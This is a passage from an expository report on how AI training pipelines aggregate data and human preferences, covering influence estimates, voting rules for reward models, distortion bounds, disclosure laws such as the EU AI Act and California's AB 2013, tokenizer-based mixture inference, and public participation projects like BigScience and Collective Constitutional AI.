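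Suppose every query offers one response with an extra safety warning and one without. If the model picks the warning 70% of the time, its impact is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 warnings per query. Someone who values a warning at 2 units gains 0.4, and someone who values it at −1 loses 0.2. The calculation separates how far a group moved the model from who gained by it. If the model picks the warning only 60% of the time without group $n$, the group's data added 0.1 warnings per query, so the first person gained 0.2 units from that data and the second lost 0.1.

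People with the same nominal weight can have very different effects. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the effect of each of the 2,387 annotators under the rule that guarantees everyone a minimum. A few people whose minimum was hard to meet accounted for the loss in average welfare, and removing one of them let the outcome move back towards what the others wanted.

Removing one group at a time can miss influence that groups share. Suppose B and C each supply 35% of the labels and want the model to answer a question, while A supplies 30% and wants it to decline. Under majority rule, removing either B or C alone changes nothing, but removing both reverses the outcome. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, accounts for this by averaging a group's effect over every order in which the groups could be added. With ten groups, that can take 1,024 training runs.

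Removing a group also shrinks the dataset, so the developer should train another model with a random sample of the same size removed instead. Each model should also be trained several times, because results vary by chance. In the cat and dog experiment, networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on an average of 78% of test pictures, so a difference between two single runs could mostly reflect chance. With five runs each on the full data, the data without the group, and the data without the random sample, testing one group takes 15 runs, which is feasible for a reward model but rarely for pretraining.

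Training on one group's labels alone, as Ali and colleagues did, shows what those labels do by themselves but not what they add to everyone else's.

### Retraining under other weights

A developer can instead keep everyone's data and change a group's weight, for example by doubling it. This shows whether a realistic change would matter, and testing several weights shows where the effect levels off. Changing the sampling can have a different effect from changing the loss. Li and colleagues tested mixtures with seven or three parts knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the loss weight on mathematics improved both test scores in each mixture, but increasing the share of mathematics did not have the same effect. Sampling more of a source gives the model new examples, while a higher loss weight makes it learn more from the examples it already has.

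To save money, developers usually test mixture weights in short runs and apply the results to a long one. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki et al., 2026) shows how this can mislead when one source is small. Suppose a source has 120 million tokens and a 10% share of the mixture. In a run of 9.6 billion tokens, the model trains on the whole source eight times. In a test run a sixteenth as long, it trains on only half of the source, with no repetition. The test therefore doesn't capture the diminishing returns from repetition, and the source looks more valuable than it will be in the full run.

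The remedy is to shrink the source as well, using only 7.5 million of its tokens in the test so that the model again sees them eight times. Zhou and colleagues mixed a small set of Wikipedia articles with web text and looked for the mixture that made a model best at predicting other Wikipedia articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the ordinary short test recommended almost pure Wikipedia when the best mixture was mostly web text, an error of 85 percentage points in the share of web text. With matched repetition, the error was 10 points. To get similar accuracy without matching, they had to combine tests of several lengths, which used between 19% and 94% as many tokens as the full run.

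Matching doesn't always help. It raised the error from 25 to 55 points for their smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. They also scored mixtures only on text like the small source, not on the models' opinions. The problem is still likely to affect tests on minority languages and groups, because developers have to repeat data from those sources. An ordinary short test would overstate how much those groups gain from a larger share.

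### Influence estimates

An influence estimate predicts the effect of a small change in weight without retraining. For a reward model whose scores are weighted sums of features, Wojtowicz and colleagues give the formula

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = (p_n - \hat p)\,H^{-1}\alpha$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the extra share of the training data given to one source, such as annotator $n$'s answers to one comparison. The chance that $n$ prefers the first response is $p_n$, the fitted model's chance is $\hat p$, and $\alpha$ is the difference in features between the two responses. The matrix $H$ measures how firmly the rest of the data hold the parameters in place. A source therefore has a large influence if it disagrees with the model about something that little other data addresses.

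Suppose the data contain one pair of responses and 80% of the labels favour the first. The fitted score difference is ln 4, or 1.39, and $H$ is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For a source that always favours the second response, the influence is (0 − 0.8) / 0.16 = −5. Adding labels from that source equal to 1% of the current data should therefore lower the score difference by 0.05, and the exact decrease is 0.049.

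The estimate is much worse for large changes. Removing the whole 20% minority corresponds to $\varepsilon = -0.25$, so the formula predicts a score difference of 2.64, which means a 93% preference for the first response. But every remaining label favours the first response, so the fitted preference approaches 100%. Influence estimates measure the effect of giving a group slightly more weight, while retraining without the group shows what would have happened in its absence.

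Adding up the influences of all sources also doesn't measure fairness. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in a model fitted to pooled labels, the sources' effects on total welfare average to zero, even if giving some sources more weight would raise welfare and giving others more weight would lower it.

The formula needs only one trained model, but $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter. That makes 225 entries for a model with 15 features and $10^{18}$ for one with a billion parameters, so any estimate for a large language model has to approximate the matrix. The formula also assumes that the training objective has a single best solution, which is not generally true of neural networks. A developer who uses influence estimates for a large model should therefore check a few of them by retraining.

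### Opinion tests of reward models

An opinion test compares a finished reward model's scores with how different groups answered a survey. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models in these steps:

1. Give the model a survey question with each possible answer, and record the scores.
2. Turn the scores into percentages with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.
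3. Measure how far these percentages are from each group's answers, and average over the questions.
4. Rank the groups by how well the model matches them.

One of Yang's datasets has 493 questions from US opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. The models' rankings of these groups were similar, with an average correlation of 0.67. Agreement was strong for income groups (0.91) but weak for ethnic groups (0.3). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Occhipinti and colleagues found that their language models best matched White, college-educated annotators. The two studies used different kinds of models and questions, so neither result reliably predicts which groups an untested model will match.

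The test is easy to run because it needs neither retraining nor the training data. However, a match doesn't show that a group's data caused it, since the model may match a group that supplied no labels but agrees with one that did.

The result also depends on how far apart the model's scores are. Suppose 60% of one group and 90% of another choose "yes". A model that scores "yes" 0.4 points above "no" gives "yes" a probability of 60%, which matches the first group. Multiplying all the scores by five raises that probability to 88%, which is closer to the second group, although the top-scoring answer is unchanged. An auditor should therefore repeat the test with the scores scaled up and down, and with the same number of human answers from each group.

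A poor match is also hard to correct with a prompt. Yang told the reward models which group's views to adopt, and most matched that group better without the instruction. When Occhipinti and colleagues told instruction-following models to answer as a Black annotator, the models' ratings moved further from those of actual Black annotators.

It makes sense for a developer with a limited budget to start with an opinion test of the finished reward model, which costs the least. If the model matches a group's opinions poorly, influence estimates can suggest which labels are responsible. The developer can then retrain the reward model with different weights on those labels, and save the more expensive pretraining experiments for any gaps that remain.

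## Choosing a rule and writing it down

A developer who knows which rule a pipeline follows can keep it or replace it. Most published replacements concern preference training.

### One set of ballots under eight rules

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 ballots that shows how much the rules can disagree. Four voters rank the options A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B and two C > B > A. A majority prefers A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8).

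| Rule | How it decides | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Most wins over all rivals and voters | – | – | 100% |
| Copeland | Most head-to-head majorities | tie | tie | tie |
| Instant runoff | Drop the option with the fewest first places, then repeat | 100% | – | – |
| Kemeny | Find the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes | – | 100% | – |
| Veto | Fewest last places | – | – | 100% |
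| Maximal lottery | Probabilities that no rival beats on average | 27% | 64% | 9% |
| Population-proportional | Estimate first-choice shares from comparisons | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Random dictatorship | Follow one random voter | 35% | 39% | 26% |

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that wins or ties, on average, against every fixed answer and every other lottery. In the example, the probabilities are 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C. Suppose a rival always answers A. The lottery draws C once in 11 times and wins by 7 votes, and it draws B seven times in 11 and loses by 1 vote, so its average margin is zero. The average margin is also zero against a rival that always answers B or always answers C. If one option beats every other option head to head, the lottery gives it all the probability.

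Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery without fitting reward scores. The model plays against versions of itself, and training raises the probability of responses that people prefer to the opponent's.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tested a method of this kind on a model with 2 billion parameters, using 2,048 simulated comparisons for each set of preferences. With the five voters who split over red, blue and green, ordinary RLHF almost always answered red, while the lottery method almost always answered blue, the majority's favourite. When the researchers removed green, RLHF switched to blue and the lottery method's answers did not change. With three voters whose preferences formed a cycle, the lottery method gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF arbitrarily settled on one.

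The method has two weaknesses. If 51% prefer one of two answers, that answer gets all the probability and the one preferred by the other 49% gets none. Exact copies of a response do no harm, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still change the lottery, however close they are.

### Distortion

The main argument for Nash learning is a guarantee about average usefulness, stated in terms of distortion. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average usefulness to the average usefulness a method achieves.

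Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A's supporters value A at 0.1 and B at 0, while B's supporters value B at 1 and A at 0. On average, A is worth 0.06 and B is worth 0.4, so majority rule picks A even though B is worth 6.7 times as much. Distortion is the worst-case value of this factor, because votes don't record how much people care, as in the Pell Grant example. Under majority rule it has no upper limit, since A's supporters might care even less. Tossing a coin between the two answers limits it to 2.

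Real annotators' choices reveal a little more about how strongly they care, because people who barely care choose less consistently. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with sharpness $\eta$ and values every response between 0 and 1. At $\eta = 5$, A's supporters choose A only 62% of the time and B's supporters choose B over 99% of the time. A then wins just 38% of comparisons, so majority rule picks B. At $\eta = 50$, people choose their preferred response so consistently that A wins 60% again.

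Gölz and colleagues also proved the lower limit of about $\eta/2$ for any method that gets one comparison per person. Its exact form is

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

and Nash learning reaches it as the number of comparisons grows.

| Sharpness η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion | Guaranteed share of the best average |
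|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 20% |

For large $\eta$, the Borda rule's worst case is at least about twice as bad. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use a compact version of the proof for Nash learning:

1. Take a person who values the lottery's answer at $u$ and the best possible policy's answer at $v$. The chance that this person prefers the lottery's answer, minus the chance of the opposite, is $2\sigma(\eta(u-v))-1$.
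2. This quantity is never larger than $2\eta\,(u/4-\ell v)$, where $\ell = (\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)/\eta$.
3. A maximal lottery never loses on average, so the average of the first quantity is at least zero. The average of the second must then be too.
4. If $W$ is the lottery's average usefulness and $W^*$ is the best possible, it follows that $W/4 \ge \ell W^*$. The ratio $W^*/W$ is therefore at most $1/(4\ell)$, which equals the formula above.

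RLHF compares worse once training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion can then grow exponentially with $\eta$. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this growth to a mismatch between the responses that annotators compared and those the starting model tends to produce. If there is no mismatch and extreme rewards are limited, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. A developer who wants to keep RLHF should therefore collect comparisons of responses from the model it is about to train.

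A model that treats users differently according to their preferences can do better than any single lottery. If half the users value only A and half value only B, any fixed lottery has an average usefulness of 0.5, while a model that is given each user's type can reach 1. Brodkey and colleagues extend the distortion guarantee to every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion was 1.08 under their method and 1.28 under Nash learning. The method requires information about which groups each user belongs to when it answers, and it does not improve on the general bound for groups that reveal nothing about preferences.

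### Losses built for a chosen voting rule

A developer can also keep the reward model and change its loss. With the Bradley–Terry loss, a pair that the model ranks wrongly by 1 point adds 1.3 to the total, and one it ranks wrongly by 10 points adds 10. An and colleagues propose a "soft Kemeny" loss that levels off at 1, so the same two errors add 0.73 and nearly 1. The total is then close to the number of votes that the model's ranking contradicts, which the Kemeny rule minimises. They also propose a "soft Copeland" loss, which is lower when the model ranks a pair correctly but stops falling as the gap widens.

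In tests on simulated preferences over five to nine options, with a free score for each option, the soft Kemeny loss always selected an option that beat all the others. The soft Copeland loss did so when the majorities were stable, while the Bradley–Terry loss often failed to select such an option.

The proofs for the "soft Copeland" loss show that it ranks each pair correctly when the model considers that pair alone, but not that it follows Copeland's rule when one set of scores has to fit all pairs. In that case, a sharp version of the loss counts contradicted votes, as the soft Kemeny loss does, so it should pick the Kemeny winner if the Copeland and Kemeny winners differ. A more direct way to implement Copeland's rule is to first take a large panel's majority vote on each pair.

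Because the soft Kemeny loss levels off, a pair that the model ranks very wrongly produces almost no correction, so training can get stuck. An and colleagues did not test either loss on a language model.

### Giving each group a share

The rules so far can leave a large minority with nothing. In *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, an earlier version of *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to give each option a probability close to the share of people who like it best. Comparisons don't reveal that share, but they do set an upper limit on it. Everyone whose first choice is A votes for A in every comparison that includes it, so the share of people who like A best can't be larger than A's share of the vote in its weakest comparison.

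In the 23 ballots, the weakest results are 8 votes for A, 11 for B and 10 for C. Their sum is 29, so the method gives the options probabilities of 8/29, 11/29 and 10/29. Each option is then certain to get at least 23/29, or 79%, of its supporters' true share, and A gets exactly that.

No method can guarantee every group such a share and also always pick an option that beats all rivals, because giving the winner everything leaves the others with nothing. Kim and colleagues include a setting that adjusts the balance between these two aims. With 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional version gave every film at least 49% of its supporters' share, on average over repeated runs, while RLHF and Nash learning gave some films nothing. However, people preferred the proportional version's recommendations to random ones only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for the other two. In tests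 with a small language model and simulated annotators, the proportional version was only slightly more proportional than direct preference optimisation in two cases and less proportional in a third.

Jury learning, by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, lets the developer decide each group's share of the jury. A model learns to predict how each annotator would label an item, using that person's past labels and background. The developer allocates the seats, for example six of twelve to women, and the system fills them with annotators from the pool, predicts their votes and combines them. It repeats this with many juries to reduce the effect of chance.

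Suppose a joke is about a group that makes up 10% of the population. In that group 90% find it offensive, compared with 34% of everyone else, so about 40% of the whole population does. A proportional jury would on average allow the joke. If the group held half the seats, 62% of jurors would be expected to object, and the jury would usually reject the joke. The allocation of seats therefore decides the verdict, but anyone can see the allocation and argue about it, which is harder with a loss weight. However, the developer must keep annotators' identities, collect background data and rely on predictions of how people would judge an item they never saw.

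### What the rule requires annotators to provide

Some rules require information that ordinary preference data do not contain. Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between two answers and picks at random. In another population, half the people love the first answer and hate the second, and the other half feel the opposite. With one comparison per person, both populations split 50/50. Applying a rule meant to protect the worst-off person requires knowing which population the data came from, and that cannot be determined from these comparisons.

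Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, show how little more would help. Imagine that half the people in one town want more jokes in answers and half want fewer, and nobody there cares about detail. In a second town, people split in the same way over detail and don't care about jokes. Each person makes two comparisons:

- a funny, detailed answer against a dry, short one
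- a funny, short answer against a dry, detailed one.

In both towns, half the people choose the funny answer in each comparison. But in the first town each person chooses funny both times or dry both times, while in the second each person chooses funny once and dry once. Linking each person's two choices shows what people in a town disagree about. Very funny answers would divide people in the first town and leave those in the second indifferent.

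Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, which lets a developer apply any rule based on that distribution. One graded comparison per person, which asks whether they strongly prefer a response, is also enough for almost any definition of "strongly". These results assume that usefulness is a weighted sum of known features, that developers can write pairs of responses that differ in any direction, and that they ask enough people. Developers must also keep annotator identifiers, because without them two comparisons from one person look the same as single comparisons from two people.

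Under the same assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average usefulness. This is consistent with the distortion bound because Ge and colleagues scale everyone's preferences to the same overall strength, which rules out a population in which B's supporters care ten times as much as A's.

Some preferences are about a whole pattern of answers, so comparisons of single answers cannot reveal them. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives an example with two goods and two recipients, where each decision allocates one good. Someone who wants each recipient to get something has no reason to favor either recipient when judging each decision on its own. Similarly, someone who wants a chatbot's political examples to be balanced over many conversations cannot express that preference by judging one reply, so a developer would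 need to show them sets of replies.

### Whether the choice of rule is arbitrary

Arrow's theorem explains why no rule in the first table has every attractive property. It shows that only a dictatorship can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The method must produce a consistent ranking from any set of individual rankings, it must rank A above B if everyone prefers A to B, and its order of A and B may depend only on how people rank those two. In the 23 ballots, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so following the majority on each pair doesn't produce a ranking. A majority rule can break this cycle only by using votes on other pairs to decide the order of a pair, which the last condition forbids.

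The political scientist William Riker concluded in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) that election results have little meaning as an expression of the will of the people, because another reasonable voting method could have produced a different winner from the same votes. The same argument applies to training. A developer who wants answer C from those ballots can choose the Borda rule and cite the value of compromise, one who wants B can choose Kemeny and cite the value of majorities, and one who wants A can use an instant runoff. Each developer has a respectable reason, but could have chosen that reason after seeing the result.

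Conitzer and colleagues take the opposite view, that social choice theory can guide the choice because it identifies what each method gives up. A stated goal can narrow the options a great deal. If a developer wants the best guarantee of average usefulness from single comparisons, the distortion results favour maximal lotteries. If the goal is to help the worst-off voter, *Optimal Voting* (2026) finds that veto does best on average among all rules that award points by rank, given many voters and certain assumptions about how people's preferences vary. Letting the rule choose at random also loosens Arrow's limits, because maximal lotteries satisfy versions of his conditions adapted to random outcomes.

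Having a goal therefore makes a developer's choice of rule much less arbitrary, but the goal can't come from the ballots or the theorems. Riker's worry remains serious if the developer chooses the rule after seeing the results. Developers can reduce it by committing to a rule before collecting labels and later publishing how often other rules would have picked a different response. If the rules nearly always pick the same response, the choice between them makes little difference.

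### A record for one training run

The record below describes a fictional chatbot, Marlow, and its figures are invented. The company's stated goal is to maximize average usefulness to its users. It measured changes on 2,000 contested questions unless otherwise noted.

| Step | Unit counted | Weight | Combining function | Who decided | Reason | Alternative tried | Change in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
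| Deduplication | Cluster of similar pages | 1 in each crawl | One random copy kept | Data team | Better test scores | One copy across all crawls | 3% of answers changed sides |
| Language shares | Token | Sampling exponent of 0.7 | Average loss | Head of pretraining | Most users write in large languages | Exponent of 0.3 | Swahili test score up 4 points, English down 1 |
| Fine-tuning | Token | Equal | Average over the batch | Nobody (library default) | None | Average within each response first | Answers 18% shorter |
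| Annotation | Person | Equal, whatever the number of labels | All labels kept | Policy lead | Disagreement is real | Majority label | Refusals to joke about religion fell from 31% to 22% |
| Reward model | Person | As in annotation | Bradley–Terry loss, close to Borda | Alignment team | Broad acceptability | Majority vote first, close to Copeland | Top-scoring answer changed on 9% of questions |
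| Reinforcement learning | Prompt | Highest at pass rates near 50% | Average advantage (GRPO) | Nobody (library default) | None | None, too expensive | Unknown |
| Decoding | Generated answer | Its probability, sharpened | Sampling at temperature 0.7 | Product team | Fewer odd replies | Temperature of 1 | A view held by 20% rose from 12% to 20% of answers |

Entries such as "nobody" and "unknown" help a reviewer decide where to look first. The company should also report how much outputs vary between identical runs. If chance alone changes the top answer on 8% of questions, the 9% in the table may mean very little.

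Listing the steps together can also reveal conflicts between them. Marlow's annotation step counts each person equally, but its fine-tuning step counts tokens, so people who wrote long sample answers had more influence there. The company may be content with that, but someone would have to say so in the record.

The company can test some alternatives without a full training run. It can try another temperature on the finished model and another merging method on a new reward model. For deduplication and language shares, it can train small models, if it notes their size.

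### What existing documentation asks for

Developers already have several templates for describing data and models. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, which answer questions about why and how someone made a dataset. Soon afterwards, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which report a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. CrowdWorkSheets, by Mark Díaz and colleagues (2022), focuses on annotators and their disagreements.

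| Field in the record | Datasheets | Model cards | CrowdWorkSheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | What each entry represents | – | Individual annotators' answers |
| Weight | How the makers sampled the data | – | Whose perspectives to seek out or exclude |
| Combining function | Cleaning and labelling steps | – | How individual answers became final labels |
| Who decided | Who created the dataset | Who developed the model | – |
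| Reason | Purpose of the dataset | Intended use | Reasons for selecting annotators |
| Alternative tried | – | – | – |
| Change in outputs | – | Results by group, for the finished model only | – |

CrowdWorkSheets come closest, since a developer who fills one in has most of the information for the annotation row. Datasheets cover much of the deduplication row because they include questions about sampling, redundancy and cleaning. But a datasheet describes a single dataset, which has no share of the mixture until a developer combines it with others. A model card describes the finished model, so it can report that Swahili speakers get worse answers without mentioning the exponent that contributed to this.

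None of the three templates has a specific field for how the developer averaged the loss or which voting rule the reward model approximates. They also have no field for what the model would have done under another rule, which is the hardest to fill in after training because the developer may have deleted the annotator identifiers or intermediate models it would need. It is easiest to start the record before training, by filling in the goal and the planned rule for each step.

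## Letting outsiders check and contest the choice

A developer can keep a full record of its rules and show it to nobody. Outsiders may want to see which rule it used, verify that its account is true, and get the rule changed. The developer can meet one of these wishes without meeting the others. For example, if it publishes the share of Swahili in its training data, Swahili speakers can see the choice, but they can't tell whether the figure is right and have no say in the share used next time.

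### What disclosure laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the training content, using an official template. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers 12 topics.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training but says companies need not disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources". For text, a company ticks a box for under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The table compares the template with the text of the California law, as reproduced by FindLaw (2025).

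| Part of the pipeline | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets and of the top 10% of scraped domains by size (fewer for small companies) | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Deduplication | – | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why |
| Shares of sources | – | Only the number of data points, which may be a range |
| Languages | General description | – |
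| Loss weights and averaging | – | – |
| Annotators | Narrative description of human-labelled data | Types of labels |
| Merging of labels | – | – |

One stated aim of the EU template is to help companies that build on a model assess how diverse its data are. It can't help much without the share of training that each language or dataset makes up. Suppose two models each train on 7 trillion tokens of English and Swahili, but one sees 350 billion tokens of Swahili and the other 700 million. Both developers tick the same box for data size and list the same languages. Readers also can't tell a dataset's weight from its name, because a developer can train on it once or ten times.

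These gaps are partly deliberate. The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, including the precise way companies curate their data. California's legislature considered requiring a description of each dataset but settled for the high-level summary, according to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup. Much of both laws also concerns copyright and personal data. An illustrator needs the name of the source to find out whether a company used a drawing, but finding out how much a group's text counted requires the weight given to that text.

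### Enforcement by late 2026

The EU duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duty only since 2 August 2026. It can order corrections and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were mainly about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

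California's law took effect in January 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. In March, a federal judge refused to block the law temporarily. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the disclosure duty remains in force (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law sets no penalties, and to enforce it the state would probably have to sue under its unfair competition law.

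The disclosures so far are very general. OpenAI's covers all its systems together and names broad groups of data, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Nobody could work out from it how much weight any language or group of annotators was given.

### Inferring a mixture from the tokenizer

A disclosure can also be wrong. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, in its training data. The judge doubted that the list was complete.

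Outsiders can sometimes check part of a mixture without the developer's help. In *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Jonathan Hayase and colleagues showed that a tokenizer contains traces of the text used to build it. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text, merges it into a new token and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers often publish the resulting list of merges because other software needs it to split text in the same way. Each merge shows which pair was the most frequent at that point, so the order of the list limits what the mixture could have been. The method works in these steps:

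1. Collect sample text for each category that might be in the mixture, such as each language.
2. Apply the merges to the samples in order. Before each merge, count how often every adjacent pair occurs in each sample.
3. Write down what each merge implies. If category $i$ has share $a_i$ and pair $p$ occurs in it at rate $c_i(p)$, then the merged pair $m$ must satisfy

$$\sum_i a_i\, c_i(m) \;\ge\; \sum_i a_i\, c_i(p) \qquad \text{for every other pair } p$$

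4. Find the shares that satisfy these inequalities with the smallest total violation. Some violation is normal because the samples only resemble the original text.

Suppose a tokenizer was trained on a mixture of English and Spanish. Per 1,000 letter pairs, "th" occurs 24 times in English and never in Spanish, while "de" occurs 6 times in English and 30 times in Spanish. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, "th" was at least as common as "de" in the mixture. The English share $a$ must then satisfy $24a \ge 6a + 30(1-a)$, so it is at least 62.5%. Later, the tokenizer merged "qu" (3 in English, 18 in Spanish) before "ng" (10 in English, 1 in Spanish). That requires $3a + 18(1-a) \ge 10a + (1-a)$, so English is at most 71%. Thousands of further merges narrow the range.

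Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had trained themselves. It recovered mixtures of languages very accurately, and mixtures of English sources less accurately, because books and web pages share most of their vocabulary. They estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that about 60% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's was code.

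These figures describe the tokenizer's training text, which may differ from the model's. A developer can balance the languages for the tokenizer but not for the model, or reuse an old tokenizer, so GPT-3.5 did not necessarily train on 60% code. If the outsider leaves out a category, the method assigns its share to the other categories. The merge list contains no information about loss weights or annotators, and a developer can keep it private.

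The estimate is still useful because the tokenizer's mixture affects how many tokens each language needs per word, and therefore what its speakers pay and how much their text counts under per-token averaging. If a company says it built the tokenizer from its pretraining mixture, outsiders can also check its published shares against the estimate.

### Models with open data

With a fully open model, outsiders can examine the data directly. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 3 with its training data, code and intermediate versions of the model. In 2025, Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus with code to rebuild its training data, which covers more than 1,000 languages. An outsider can count the tokens in each language, read the loss function and train a small model with a different sampling exponent.

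The political comparison by Ceron and colleagues depended on such access. Of their three model families, only OLMo 3 offered both intermediate versions and post-training data, so it was the only one they could follow from one training stage to the next. They drew a random sample of 500,000 documents from its main pretraining dataset, which takes up about 4 terabytes, and did not need to process the rest.

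Auditing open data has limits. Few outsiders can afford to retrain a full-sized model, and a public preference dataset may lack the annotator identifiers needed to count people instead of labels. Open models also share sources, so they are not independent cases. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 shares two large datasets with Apertus and seven datasets with SmolLM3. Findings about any of these models are only indirect evidence about a closed one.

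### Three projects that gave people a say

BigScience, an international project of more than 1,000 researchers, trained the language model BLOOM in 2022. The organisers started with eight widely spoken languages and invited fluent speakers to join. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose sources and guide the processing. The final model covered 46 languages. Participants picked the sources for about 62% of the training text, and the rest came from a web crawl.

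This gave language communities real control over which texts went into the training data, but much less over how much weight their languages received. Twenty Niger-Congo languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, together made up about 0.03% of the training data, compared with 30% for English. Participants were also mostly researchers with time to volunteer, so they could supply knowledge of a language but had no mandate from its speakers.

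In Collective Constitutional AI, the 2023 Anthropic experiment that Abiri cites, about a thousand Americans submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis. This online platform sorts participants into groups by how they vote. Anthropic and its partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, ranked each statement by multiplying its rates of agreement in each group. A statement with 90% support in one group and 30% in the other scores 0.27, while one with 60% in both scores 0.36. Both have the same average support if the groups are equally large, so the score favours agreement across groups, much as Nash welfare does.

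Anthropic then trained two small models, one on its own constitution and one on the public's. The second showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well at language and mathematics. Anthropic kept it as a research model but later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

The organisers decided which statements to remove, which to merge and how to reword the rest. Merging matters because constitutional AI, as Anthropic first described it, draws one principle at random for each comparison. If two of 50 principles become one, their combined chance of being drawn falls from 4% to about 2%. Anthropic also kept control of the pretraining data and the other training that makes the model helpful.

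In OpenAI's 2025 worldwide collective alignment survey, participants ranked possible answers to contested prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec and adopted changes to that document. How closely a model's behaviour follows the revised Model Spec depends on how OpenAI writes the training examples and how much weight it gives them, which participants did not decide.

In all three projects, participants had more influence over which languages, sources or principles were included than over how much weight each received. BigScience came closest to sharing control of the weights, because choosing sources also affects how much text each language has. A developer who invites the public to write principles but keeps every weight private lets them see and influence only part of the decision.

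### What a challenge needs

Developers choose whether to hold a consultation, but a right to contest lets other people start the process. Kars Alfrink and colleagues, in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), list features that would help, including explanations, requests for human review and tools for outside scrutiny. Much of this field deals with decisions about one person, such as a refused loan. A training weight slightly affects millions of people, and none of them is notified. Challenging a weight still requires somebody with standing to bring the challenge, reasons to argue about, a reviewer and a remedy.

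The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about a missing or inadequate training summary only from companies that build AI systems on the model. The general public has a separate complaints tool, but it excludes the articles that require the summary, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A third tool accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a developer. A Swahili speaker who only uses a chatbot therefore has no formal route of their own to complain about the summary. A company that complains must give its name, and the supplier it depends on can gain access to the file.

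To understand the reasons for a choice, a challenger needs something like the record of units, weights and alternatives described earlier. An and Du suggest that the conditions of social choice theory can serve as an "audit vocabulary", which would make complaints more precise. For example, "the model ignores us" is hard to test, but a reviewer can check whether a reward model gave the lower score to an answer that every annotator preferred to the alternative.

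The reviewer should be someone other than the team that made the choice, with access to the data and enough computing power to run influence tests. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts. An open letter summarised by Uuk warns that the most demanding duties still rely on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. The EU would probably use that capacity to address cyberattacks and loss of control before checking the weights in a data mixture.

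### Remedies short of retraining

A reviewer who finds a weight indefensible can order some remedies for the existing model and leave others for the next one, without making the developer start again.

| Complaint | Change to the current model | Change for the next model |
|---|---|---|
| A minority's view almost never appears | Raise the sampling temperature, or have answers present several views | Change the shares of sources |
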